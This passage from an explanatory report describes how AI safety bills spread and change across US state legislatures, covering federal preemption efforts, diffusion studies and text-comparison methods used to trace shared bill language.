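# How AI safety bills spread and change across US state legislatures

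## State legislatures, AI bills and the idea of policy diffusion

State legislatures write most American law on artificial intelligence. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute, and lawmakers in nearly every state have introduced bills on subjects from hiring software to the largest general-purpose models. Many of these bills resemble one another because sponsors take definitions, duties and sometimes whole sections from bills in other states, or from templates supplied by companies, advocacy groups and lawmakers' networks.

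Political scientists study this kind of spread as policy diffusion, the process by which one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. Similar laws alone do not prove diffusion, because the definition requires one government to influence another. Two legislatures that ignored each other might still pass near-identical chatbot rules in the same spring because the same news story alarmed members of both.

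Three families of bills matter most for AI safety. A family is a set of bills in different states that descend from a common text. High-risk AI bills regulate AI that companies use in important decisions about people, such as hiring, lending or housing. Colorado enacted a broad one in 2024. Frontier bills put duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, gives a legal threshold for these models of more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Chatbot bills set rules for conversational systems, especially "companion" products that simulate a lasting relationship with the user.

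A safety provision is a clause meant to prevent or reveal harm from an AI system. In a high-risk bill, it may be a duty to assess a system's impact before using it, and in a frontier bill, a duty to report serious incidents to a regulator. Goodwin describes two chatbot laws, one in California that requires chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis line and one in Oregon that requires them to remind minors to take a break at least every three hours. Definitions and liability defences are not safety provisions, though they can determine how much a safety provision covers. A requirement only to tell customers that they are dealing with a machine is a borderline case. It matters because legislatures have often kept this requirement and dropped the stronger duties around it.

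### The path of a bill, and where outside text gets in

Only a legislator, or in some states a committee, can introduce a bill, but the sponsor rarely writes the legal text. The sponsor takes a request to the legislature's drafting office, whose lawyers put it into statutory language, fit it to the state's existing code and check for conflicts with other law. Outside text enters most easily at this point, when a sponsor can bring a page of notes, another state's act or a lobbyist's finished draft. The drafters correct the form but generally don't consider whether a testing requirement would actually identify a dangerous system.

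The bill then receives a number and goes to a committee, where most bills die. During the 2025 sessions, analysts at the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry, academia and civic groups, tracked roughly two dozen high-risk AI bills. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) reports that 19 of them never moved past introduction. A bill that gets a hearing draws companies, agencies and advocates, many of whom bring amendments already drafted in legal language. The committee can accept amendments one at a time or replace the bill's entire text with a substitute.

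After a bill passes a floor vote in one chamber, the second chamber repeats the process, except in Nebraska, which has only one. If the two chambers pass different versions, either one accepts the other's version or a few members from each write a compromise, often in the last days of the session, when few other people have time to read it. A bill can lose most of its original contents along the way but keep the same number. Connecticut's SB 2 of 2025 began as a broad framework for high-risk AI. The version that the state Senate passed dealt mainly with transparency, and it did not become law.

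The governor can sign the bill, veto it or, in most states, let it become law unsigned. Sponsors give up clauses to avoid a veto, so a governor's objections can change a bill without one. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, June 2026), an Associated Press story, described lawmakers replacing wide-ranging AI measures, which governors had vetoed or derailed as too onerous for the industry, with narrower ones. New York's governors also negotiate "chapter amendments", agreed changes that the legislature enacts after the governor has signed the original bill. A signed act can also change before it takes effect, as when Colorado replaced its 2024 law in May 2026.

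State legislatures differ widely in legislative capacity, meaning the staff, time and expertise they have for writing and checking bills. Researchers usually measure it with an index of legislative professionalism. California's legislature sits for most of the year, pays its members a full-time salary and employs around two thousand staff. The Texas legislature meets in regular session for 140 days every second year. Utah's annual session lasts 45 days, and New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year. A member with no policy staff and six weeks to act has an obvious reason to start from somebody else's text, and fewer colleagues who might notice that it does not suit their state.

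### Why a second state follows the first

Accounts of diffusion usually name four mechanisms, which differ in why the second government acts.

In policy learning, lawmakers base their decisions on what happened elsewhere, which can stop a policy as well as spread it. Gluck and colleagues found that in 2025 legislators turned from broad frameworks like Colorado's toward narrower disclosure rules, while industry and free-market groups argued that such frameworks would stifle innovation. Colorado's act had not yet taken effect, so other states could learn about the political trouble it caused but not whether it reduced discrimination.

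Competition spreads policies when states fear losing business to one another or hope to attract it. The spread of regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products with some rules suspended, fits this pattern. Utah created one for AI in 2024, and Texas followed in 2025. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned at a Washington panel in December 2026 that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult.

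Imitation means following an earlier adopter because it is prominent or respected, without weighing results. Colorado is an example here too, since no other state enacted a comparable law in 2025, yet Gluck and colleagues describe Colorado's definitions as "quietly influential". A legislator who borrows a definition before any court or agency has applied it has no results to weigh and is trusting its source.

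The fourth mechanism is pressure from a higher level of government, through money, lawsuits or its own laws. In executive order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

A single case seldom shows which mechanism was at work. In 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, a frontier bill that took up elements of laws California and New York had passed the year before. Its supporters may have judged those laws sound, or they may have followed two large and visible states, and the bill's text is consistent with either explanation. Illinois also added a requirement that an independent auditor review whether developers comply with their own safety policies. Changes that a later state makes to a policy it takes from an earlier one are called reinvention. Reinvention can remove protections as well as add them, so a map of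 which states have "adopted" a policy may hide large differences in what the policy requires.

A model bill is a template written for many legislatures by a company, trade association, advocacy group or network of legislators. Two states that work from the same template can end up with the same wording even if neither looked at the other.

### How many bills, and how many laws

Published counts of AI bills for the same year differ by a factor of about five because trackers include different kinds of bills. For 2025, Gluck and colleagues counted 210 bills in 42 states, and they acknowledge that other trackers list more than 1,000. They counted only bills that could directly or indirectly affect private companies that develop or deploy AI. They left out bills that merely mention AI, updates to criminal statutes, and legislation in areas such as elections, housing, agriculture and public education.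 They included bills on government agencies' own use of AI when those bills would probably bind private vendors.

Goodwin reported more than 1,500 AI bills under consideration by mid-June 2026. It is fairer to compare that figure with the 1,000-plus than with the 210, which would suggest a sevenfold rise that never happened. Even the fairer comparison is loose, because some trackers count identical bills in a state's two chambers twice, and many states carry unfinished bills from the first year of a two-year term into the second. Two other accounts are better evidence that activity grew. Gluck told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, found AI legislation in nearly every state that held a session. CCIA lobbies against a patchwork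 of state rules and so has an interest in reporting a large number, but its account agrees with Gluck's.

Far fewer bills become law. Gluck and colleagues report that around 9 percent of their 210 did, which would be about 19 laws, most of them on government use of AI or state investment. Their enactment rates for separate categories of industry bills imply closer to 30 laws, so the percentages are best read as rough. When they published in October 2025, governors had signed eleven of the bills that directly affected private companies, and nine more awaited a governor's decision. Goodwin, citing a Stanford University report, gives a count of 150 AI-related laws for 2025, which covers a much wider range of subjects.

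Democrats introduced more than three quarters of the AI bills in the 2025 count, but Republicans had sponsored nearly 41 percent of those that governors signed. Of the three safety families, high-risk bills made up between 11 and 12 percent of the total, chatbot bills about 4 percent and frontier bills about 3 percent.

### Federal pressure and the state of preemption

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Congress tried at least twice to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws and failed, according to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Trump then issued executive order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register), on December 11, 2025. The order criticizes "50 different regulatory regimes" and singles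 out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as a law that might force models to produce false results.

The order cannot repeal a state law. It works through federal agencies:

- The attorney general must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of onerous state laws and make the states that have them ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, as far as the law allows.
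- Other agencies must consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants, including a promise from the state not to enforce its law while it receives the money.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer-protection law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House released on March 20, 2026. In the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Under the proposal, states could still enforce general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, make zoning decisions about data centres, and govern their own use of AI. They could not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, or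 penalise developers for what third parties do with their models.

Under those terms, frontier bills would be almost entirely preempted because they regulate development. Chatbot bills might survive where they protect children, although the framework exempts only "generally applicable" child-protection laws, a narrower phrase than the executive order's "child safety protections". It is unclear whether high-risk bills would survive, and CSET asks whether "lawful if performed without AI" would cover automated decisions in employment and healthcare. The framework is a list of recommendations and is not binding.

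States kept legislating, but some measures were withdrawn or replaced. The White House called a Utah AI safety bill "unfixable", and its sponsor, Republican representative Doug Fiefia, withdrew it in 2026. He told the December panel that he would bring it back in the next session. In Colorado, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the 2024 act. Governor Jared Polis signed a notice-based replacement on May 14, before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A month later, the Associated Press saw no indication that the administration had gone to court against a state AI law, but Broadband Breakfast's November account is more specific. The sequence is consistent with federal pressure but does not establish it, since Colorado's act had met heavy industry opposition long before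 the order.

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a statute preempting state AI law. The FTC missed the order's March deadline and on July 1 voted only to seek comment on a draft. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's would be preempted where it conflicts with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no such power. In the House, eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

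The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It grew out of their broader draft, the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which are the main duties in the state frontier laws. States could still regulate businesses that deploy AI and set protections for minors.

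That text may not last. Democrats are due to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026), and on November 19 Trahan published a summary that calls for "floor preemption". Under this approach, federal law would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force, so a state could still adopt a stronger version of another state's frontier law. Broadband Breakfast points out that someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

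## Studies of which states introduce and pass AI bills

A single case, such as Illinois's frontier bill, cannot show whether states influence one another, so political scientists compare many states over many years. Diffusion is more plausible if a state becomes more likely to adopt a policy after certain other states have, and its own wealth and politics do not explain the change. Researchers developed these methods by studying older policies such as lotteries and smoking bans, and only a few studies apply them to AI.

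### How event history analysis works

The standard method is event history analysis, which Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry brought to the field in 1990 with a study of state lotteries. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, explain the procedure. The researcher builds a table with one row for each state in each year, usually starting when the first state adopts the policy. The outcome is 0 in every year that a state goes without the policy and 1 in the year it adopts. The state then leaves the table, because it can no longer adopt for the first time. A regression uses these rows to estimate the hazard, *h*, which is the probability that a state without the policy will adopt it that year. A simple version looks like this:

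log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *b*₁ × neighbours that have adopted + *b*₂ × ideology + *b*₃ × wealth + *b*₄ × time

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of adoption, and each *b* is how much that logarithm changes when one factor rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. Researchers usually read a positive *b*₁ as a sign of diffusion. Berry and Berry found a positive *b*₁ for lotteries, and also found that electoral politics and poor state finances affected adoption. But *b*₁ does not identify the mechanism. Legislators may have feared losing ticket sales to neighbouring states, or they may have seen a neighbour's lottery succeed.

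DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, fitted a model of this kind to 602 policies from the 1950s to the 2010s, on subjects such as education, guns and taxes. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states already had. Since then, the best predictor has been whether states controlled by the same party already had. Adding measures of voters' policy views and of migration between states weakened the effect of geography by nearly half but hardly changed the effect of party control. DellaVigna and Kim present these findings as descriptive patterns, not proof of cause. The findings are still a reason to expect that AI bills, which arrived in a partisan period, would spread more between states controlled by the same party than between neighboring states.

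### Inferring who follows whom

Researchers using event history analysis must decide in advance which states might influence one another, and most choose neighbouring states. This misses influence between distant states, such as when New Jersey and Maryland modelled energy and emissions policies on California's. In *Persistent Policy Pathways*, Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke (2014) instead inferred the links from past adoptions. The *American Political Science Review* published their article in 2015.

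The NetInf algorithm needs only the year in which each state adopted each policy. If Oregon adopts one policy soon after California, that could be chance, but if this happens with many policies, the algorithm draws a tie from California to Oregon. It gives short gaps more weight than long ones and selects a limited set of ties that can account for many adoptions. Desmarais and colleagues applied it to 187 policies. The settings that best predicted later adoptions produced 300 ties for each year, out of 2,450 possible, based on the previous 35 years.

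Only 10 to 20 percent of the ties joined neighbouring states. California and New York were leading sources, as expected, but so was Florida, which earlier rankings of innovative states had placed 12th or 13th. Florida was often first with policies that California and New York never adopted. To check the network against outside evidence, the researchers counted newspaper stories describing a law as "modeled after" another state's. States with more such stories also sent more ties, with a correlation of 0.70. The correlation fell to about 0.50 on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the weight of California and New York.

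One state can appear to follow another without any contact between them. When Desmarais and colleagues simulated adoptions that depended only on each state's own characteristics, the algorithm still inferred ties between states, and these matched those characteristics. They then added the inferred network to five earlier event history models, which raised the share of correct predictions in four of them, but by only one to three percentage points. The method finds general patterns across many policies and cannot identify a tie for a single policy, so it could not establish that Illinois followed California on frontier AI. *A Diffusion Network Event History Estimator* presents a newer method that estimates the ties and the adoption model together.

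### AI laws from 2018 to 2022

In *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024) used event history analysis to test whether 15 factors were related to when each state passed its first AI law. They then ran a similar analysis of bill introductions. They started from a National Conference of State Legislatures database that listed 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, only 27 of which had become law. The main results are below, where "weak evidence" means that a result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

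| Factor | Passing a first AI law | Introducing an AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Higher state unemployment | Less likely | Less likely |
| Higher national inflation | Less likely | Less likely (weak evidence) |
| More earlier AI bills in the state | More likely | More likely |
| Larger share of the US economy | More likely (weak evidence) | No clear relation |
| Democratic control of state government | More likely (weak evidence) | No clear relation |
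| Higher vote for Trump | No clear relation | Less likely |
| Legislative professionalism | No clear relation | No clear relation |
| A bordering state has an AI law | No clear relation | No clear relation |
| An ideologically similar state has an AI law | No clear relation | No clear relation |

Each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with a fall of about 65 percent in the odds of a first law. Parinandi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers avoid AI policy in hard times because voters link the technology to job losses. The pandemic is another possible explanation, since unemployment peaked in 2020, when many legislatures also cut their sessions short. The inflation result is even harder to interpret because the researchers used the national rate, which is the same for every state in a given year and so cannot explain why one state acted and another did not.

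The result for neighbours is too imprecise to be evidence against diffusion. The estimate for a first law is 0.86 with a standard error of 0.94, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a cut in the odds of about 60 percent to a fifteenfold rise. A much more precise estimate was unlikely with at most 27 adoptions and 15 factors.

Early results of this kind often change. Mallinson and Jansa took 83 policies that at least 42 states eventually adopted and re-estimated the model for each policy every time more states adopted it. The estimated effect of neighbours shifted substantially while fewer than about 20 states had adopted a policy, and its statistical significance could appear or disappear even later. A 2018 study that Mallinson co-wrote found that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but the pattern disappeared when he and his co-author added later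 adoptions. Mallinson and Jansa mention the AI study as an analysis of a policy whose stage in its life course is not yet known. That study covered 27 laws, whereas Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted more than 100 new AI laws in the current term alone by July 1.

A later study, *Regulating AI in State Governments* (2026), compares pairs of states to test whether one moves toward the other's policy (a dyadic model). Like the earlier study, it finds no role for proximity, but it disagrees about legislatures, attributing adoption to institutional professionalism as well as economic capacity. Simple bill counts are consistent with a loose link to professionalism at best. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, compared 43 states in the 2023–2024 sessions and found many AI bills in professional, Democratic-controlled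 legislatures such as California's and New York's. But Virginia ranked 33rd on professionalism and fifth on AI bills, and Texas ranked 24th on professionalism and seventh on AI bills.

Parinandi and colleagues also examined about 3,000 votes by individual legislators. Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support AI bills that protected consumers, such as limits on discriminatory algorithms and facial recognition. On other AI bills, mostly about economic development, they found no clear party difference. Even on consumer protection bills, the estimated chance of a Republican yes vote was 84 percent. That figure is high partly because legislative leaders seldom schedule a final vote they expect to lose.

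### Why richer states introduce more bills and see more fail

Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined 385 more recent bills in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They give the period as January 2023 to October 2025 in one passage and as the 2025 sessions in another. Either way, the set is selective and much smaller than the broadest trackers' lists.

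One study used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that states with many bills share, instead of estimating the separate effect of each condition. It scored every state on conditions such as high income, an older population or a Democratic governor. Two combinations were associated with many bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and high income with a Democratic governor. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington had both. States with few bills had a Republican-leaning electorate, or an older population together with either low income or a Republican governor.

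Denford and colleagues used these patterns to develop a model with two barriers. A material barrier stops states that lack the money and institutions to act, and an ideological barrier stops states whose leaders oppose regulation. Outside technical help might enable a poor state to act but would do little where the majority doesn't want a law. However, the researchers based the material barrier on income, poverty and age, not on political scientists' measures of legislative capacity, and a rich state can have a thinly staffed legislature. The analysis also doesn't measure what other states had already done, so it can describe where bills appear but cannot test whether they spread.

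A follow-up study, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), counted 386 bills as of October 20, 2025, and sorted them into three themes. Legislatures had passed 44 of the 114 bills on "responsible governance" (38.6 percent), and the researchers suspect that most were uncontroversial measures to build institutions. The rate was 15.5 percent for transparency and trust, a theme that includes chatbot and deepfake bills, and lowest for bills to protect individuals.

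Richer states had more failed bills and a higher failure rate. Denford and colleagues argue that a large number of bills crowds the legislative calendar, draws in more opposing groups and raises harder technical questions. They also speculate that powerful technology companies persuade legislators in wealthy Democratic-leaning states to stall bills that voters there might support. A state with more bills would be expected to have more failures, so only the higher rate needs explaining. The researchers did not directly measure crowding or lobbying.

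Their failure counts are also small. Of the 114 governance bills, 64 were still "active", which leaves six that had failed. Most legislatures had adjourned by that October, so many of the active bills had probably died without a formal vote or carried over to 2026. The failure rate therefore depends partly on whether a state formally kills bills or lets them lapse.

*Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (Kim, 2025) reports a regression on more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025. Bills were more likely to fail in states with larger economies and higher education levels. They were more likely to pass in states with greater institutional capacity and more technology employment, and when they had more co-sponsors or a sponsor whose party held both the legislature and the governorship. The size of a state's economy and its institutional capacity thus had opposite relations to passage,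 which is a reason not to use one as a stand-in for the other.

### What counts as an AI bill

Most of these studies give a bill that creates a study group the same weight as one that regulates companies. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, tried to separate them. They searched about 1.45 million state bills for AI keywords and found 3,124 that clearly concerned AI. A language model classified each bill, and people checked the classifications. Regulatory bills made up 61.7 percent. About one in four was purely procedural, creating a task force, study or report but no substantive policy. The rest promoted AI.

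Procedural bills can still affect later law, because reports from study committees can shape the bills that follow. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states that have assigned committees to study AI. But a simple count would rank a state with ten study bills above a state with one testing requirement, even though the first has not done more about AI safety. Counting only regulatory bills would still overstate the number of safety bills, because a bill can regulate AI without requiring anyone to test a system or report an incident.

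Laws on autonomous vehicles raised the same problem a decade earlier. Mallinson, Azevedo and colleagues (2023), in *The Future of AI Is in the States*, grouped laws passed from 2010 to 2023 under six headings: commercial use, insurance and liability, licensing, operator requirements, testing and privacy. Forty states had acted on at least one, but only California had acted on all six. Alabama's laws let electronically linked trucks follow one another more closely than traffic rules otherwise allow, while California required manufacturers to get a special permit before testing on public roads. A study that recorded only whether a state had an autonomous vehicle law would code both states the same way.

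Rules on the privacy of vehicle data spread least, to five states. Mallinson and colleagues suggest that such rules either take more time and expertise to write or suit particular states' circumstances. They also describe regional patterns, with cautious laws in the Northeast and more permissive ones in the South. They did not fit an event history model, so the regional pattern could come from neighbours copying one another or having similar politics.

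### Shared events, common templates and failed policies

States can act at about the same time because the same event affects them all. *Deepfakes and the Law* (2026), from CAID, a data-analytics centre at the University of Denver, found one bill on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) in 2022 and 59 in 2023 among states with calendar-year sessions. The increase came after image generators and voice-cloning tools became widely available. In a basic event history model, a state that acted in 2024 could appear to be following those that acted in 2023, even if its legislators were responding only to the tools. Researchers can account for shocks that affect every state equally by adding a separate term for each year, but this does not account for shocks that affect some states more than others, such as a scandal at a local school.

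A shared template can also make it look as if one state copied another. Much of this research uses the database of 728 policies that Boehmke, Brockway and colleagues (2020) compiled in *SPID*. According to DellaVigna and Kim, 187 of those policies came from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for states to adopt. So for roughly a quarter of the database, a later adopter may have taken its text from the commission rather than from an earlier adopter. Adoption dates alone don't show which source a state used, and the same is true of model bills on AI.

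Citations can give more direct evidence of influence. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) traces citations among the guidance documents that 35 states and Puerto Rico have issued for schools. Bills rarely cite their sources, so this method is of little use for legislation.

The choice of policies can also bias the results. Mallinson and Jansa warn of a "pro-innovation bias", because most researchers study policies that many states adopted. At least 42 states adopted each of the 83 policies in their own study, so their findings may not hold for policies that stall. In AI, the obvious example of a widely adopted policy is the law against sexual deepfakes, which 46 states had in some form by January 2026, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present*. Someone who studied only those laws would conclude that AI rules spread quickly and across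 party lines. Colorado's high-risk act, which no other state matched in 2025, would suggest the opposite.

Adoption data also don't show what a legislature removed from a bill. If Connecticut's pared-down SB 2 had become law in 2025, a dataset that records only whether a state passed an AI law would have counted it as an adoption, just as it would have counted the original version.

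## Text comparison: how much language AI bills share

A bill's wording can show which passages came from another state and which ones a committee cut, details that its adoption date can't show. Researchers use the term "text reuse" for wording that two bills share because one drew on the other or both drew on a common source. To look for it across thousands of bills, they use software that gives each pair of texts a similarity score. Different methods can give the same pair very different scores, so "80 percent similar" means little unless the reader knows the method.

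### Three ways to compare two texts

Cosine similarity compares how often two texts use each word. Suppose that only three words matter: "developer", "model" and "audit". Bill A uses them 3, 1 and 0 times, and Bill B uses them 2, 1 and 2 times. The calculation takes three steps:

- Multiply the two counts for each word and add the results: (3 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (0 × 2) = 7.
- Square each bill's counts, add them up and take the square root. This gives √10 for Bill A and √9, or 3, for Bill B.
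- Divide 7 by the product of the two roots: 7 ÷ (√10 × 3) = 7 ÷ 9.49 = 0.74.

A score of 1 means the bills use the same words in the same proportions, and 0 means they share no words. Word order has no effect, so "Developers must report to regulators" and "regulators must report to developers" score 1 against each other, although they put the duty on opposite parties.

Smith-Waterman alignment does take account of order. Temple Smith and Michael Waterman published it in 1981 as a way to match genetic sequences, and political scientists now use it to find the best-matching passage in two bills. The software puts one bill's words along the top of a grid and the other's down the side. It then gives each cell the highest of four values:

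- the score of the cell diagonally above to the left, plus a reward if the two words match or minus a penalty if they don't
- the score of the cell above, minus a penalty for skipping a word in one bill
- the score of the cell to the left, minus a penalty for skipping a word in the other bill
- zero, which lets a passage start anywhere

The highest number in the grid marks the end of the best passage, and the software traces back from there to the beginning. Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, illustrate the method with an Alaska bill and a North Carolina bill that both proposed a compact for a balanced budget. Their study gave 3 points for a match and took off 2 for a mismatch and 3 for a gap. With those settings, the score builds up like this:

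| Alaska | North Carolina | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| is amended by adding | is amended by adding | +12 | 12 |
| (gap) | a | −3 | 9 |
| new | new | +3 | 12 |
| sections | article | −2 | 10 |
| to read: article | to read: article | +9 | 19 |
| 6. | 80. | −2 | 17 |
| compact for a balanced budget | compact for a balanced budget | +15 | 32 |

The longer passage scores 32 points, even with one gap and two mismatches, while the perfect match that ends after "adding" scores only 12.

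Fuzzy matching compares characters instead of whole words. The software counts how many characters it must delete or insert to turn one sentence into another, then divides by the combined length of both. Two 100-character sentences that are 20 edits apart differ by 10 percent, so they are 90 percent similar. A "partial" version looks for the shorter text inside the longer one and ignores what surrounds it. This helps when a bill adds words around a borrowed sentence, but the added words can change its meaning. If a state added "unless the developer considers them confidential" to the end of a rule that developers must publish their test results, the two versions would still match at or near 100 percent.

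None of these methods measures legal effect. Take an invented clause:

> Before a developer makes a frontier model available to the public, the developer shall test the model for dangerous capabilities and send a written summary of the results to the attorney general.

If a legislature changes "shall" to "may", the duty disappears, but the cosine similarity between the two versions is still 0.98 (63 ÷ 64). The Smith-Waterman score is 91, compared with 96 for an exact copy, and the fuzzy score is about 98 percent. In a longer clause, the change would affect the scores even less. A high score is good evidence that two bills share wording, but someone has to read the matched passages to find out whether a safety provision survived.

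### Testing the scores on 500,000 state bills

Linder and colleagues tested whether Smith-Waterman scores identify bills with similar policies. They used about 500,000 state bills from 2008 to 2015, before AI became a common subject of legislation. Comparing every pair would have taken too much computing, so they first used a search engine to find the 500 bills most similar to each one. This produced about 225 million scores. Few pairs shared much text, and the median score was 18. About 1.3 million pairs, or 0.6 percent, scored above 100, and roughly 43,000 scored above 1,000.

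Some matches consist only of boilerplate, the stock phrases that legislatures put into bills on every subject, such as "Be It Enacted by the Senate and General Assembly". To reduce its influence, the researchers compared each matched passage with 1,000 others chosen at random and adjusted its score:

adjusted score = original score × (1 − average cosine similarity to the 1,000 passages)

A passage with a score of 100 and an average cosine similarity of 0.7 would keep only 30 points. This correction works well in a collection that covers every subject, but in a collection of AI bills alone, it could lower the score of a definition of AI that many states had copied, because the definition would look like a stock phrase.

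Linder and colleagues checked the scores against three kinds of outside evidence. One was a set of tables in which the National Conference of State Legislatures groups bills on the same policy. The researchers took 1,000 bills from 34 tables and tested whether pairs with high scores came from the same table, as about 6 percent of all pairs did. Nearly all pairs scoring above 100 came from the same table, so precision was very high, but recall was close to zero because nearly all same-table pairs scored lower. On a summary measure of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1, alignment scored 0.17, slightly above the much simpler cosine similarity method at 0.15. Random guessing scored 0.06.

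They also compared the scores with the diffusion network that Desmarais, Harden and Boehmke had inferred from adoption dates. Across 1,225 pairs of states, a tie in that network was associated with a total alignment score about 46 percent higher. The agreement is encouraging because the network was not based on bill text, though shared templates could also explain it.

The remaining test used sponsors' ideology. If text reuse reflects similar policies, bills by like-minded legislators should share more text. For most of the roughly 90 million pairs in this test, ideology made almost no difference because the bills had almost nothing in common. Among the highest-scoring pairs, the relationship was strong, and bills shared less text the further apart their sponsors' views were.

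A high alignment score is reliable evidence that two bills have similar policies, but a low score is only weak evidence that they differ. Counts of copied bills that use a high threshold are therefore best read as minimums.

In the same data, about 0.66 percent of pairs of Republican bills from different states scored above 100, compared with 0.43 percent of Democratic pairs. Linder and colleagues attribute this difference to a more unified conservative agenda, although wider use of templates could also explain it. The parties did not differ significantly above 1,000 points. The bills are too old to show whether the pattern holds for AI legislation.

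Paraphrase is one reason for the low recall. For *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills*, Kim, Griggs and colleagues (2021) had people sort 4,721 pairs of subsections from congressional bills into five categories, from identical to unrelated. They then tested how well software could reproduce the labels. Smith-Waterman alignment had an F1 score of 37.7 out of 100, a measure that combines precision and recall. A language model trained on the labelled pairs scored 76.8.

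The gap probably exaggerates alignment's weakness, because alignment produces a single number that the researchers had to divide into five categories. On whole sections of bills related to the Affordable Care Act, the two methods' results correlated almost equally well with human ratings (0.575 for alignment and 0.582 for the language model). Alignment ranked pairs about as well as the language model but was worse at sorting them into categories. Neither method solves the problem of small but important edits. Kim and colleagues point out that changing "tax credit" to "tax exemption" can produce a different policy, yet their scheme would normally put such a pair in the "almost identical" category.

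Some researchers now compare AI policies by meaning instead of wording. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) uses language-model text representations to score policy documents against written descriptions of policy features. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes that an AI agent search for related bills by meaning and then run text reuse measures on them. Searching by meaning can find a paraphrased duty that text alignment would miss. It is less useful for showing where the duty came from, because bills from two legislatures that independently decided to require audits would also look similar.

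### Matching AI bills to three templates

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), applied fuzzy matching to AI bills. It covers 1,804 bills introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, of which 1,564 were state bills (including those from Washington, D.C.) and 240 were in Congress. The researchers selected bills by keyword and left out budget bills and bills from Puerto Rico, which are mostly in Spanish.

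They compared the bills with three templates:

- the Online Civil Rights Act, from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law
- a draft that the human resources software company Workday reportedly promoted
- a model act from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a network of conservative state legislators and businesses

The software split each text into sentences and ignored those with fewer than ten words. A bill counted as "highly similar" to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences scored 80 percent or more against the bill's text on the partial fuzzy ratio.

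| Template | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Where the matching bills were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5; Illinois, Massachusetts and New York 2 each; Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3; California 2; New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

Twenty of the 25 matches were with state bills, so at most about 1.3 percent of the state bills in the sample matched a template. The percentage is low partly because the sample covers so many subjects. About 30 percent of the bills focused on setting up task forces, and many others dealt with deepfakes or schools. Pham and colleagues classed 288 state bills as "Consumer Protection & System Regulation", the group closest in subject to the Lawyers' Committee and Workday texts. Those two templates had 16 state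 matches between them, so they matched at most about 5.6 percent of the bills in that group.

The results agree fairly well with earlier reporting by The Record, a news site, which had found similarities between Workday's draft and bills in six states. Pham and colleagues confirmed five of the six. The sixth, Connecticut's 2024 bill (also numbered SB 2), did not reach the threshold. They also added an Oklahoma bill, HB 3835.

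#### What the threshold leaves out

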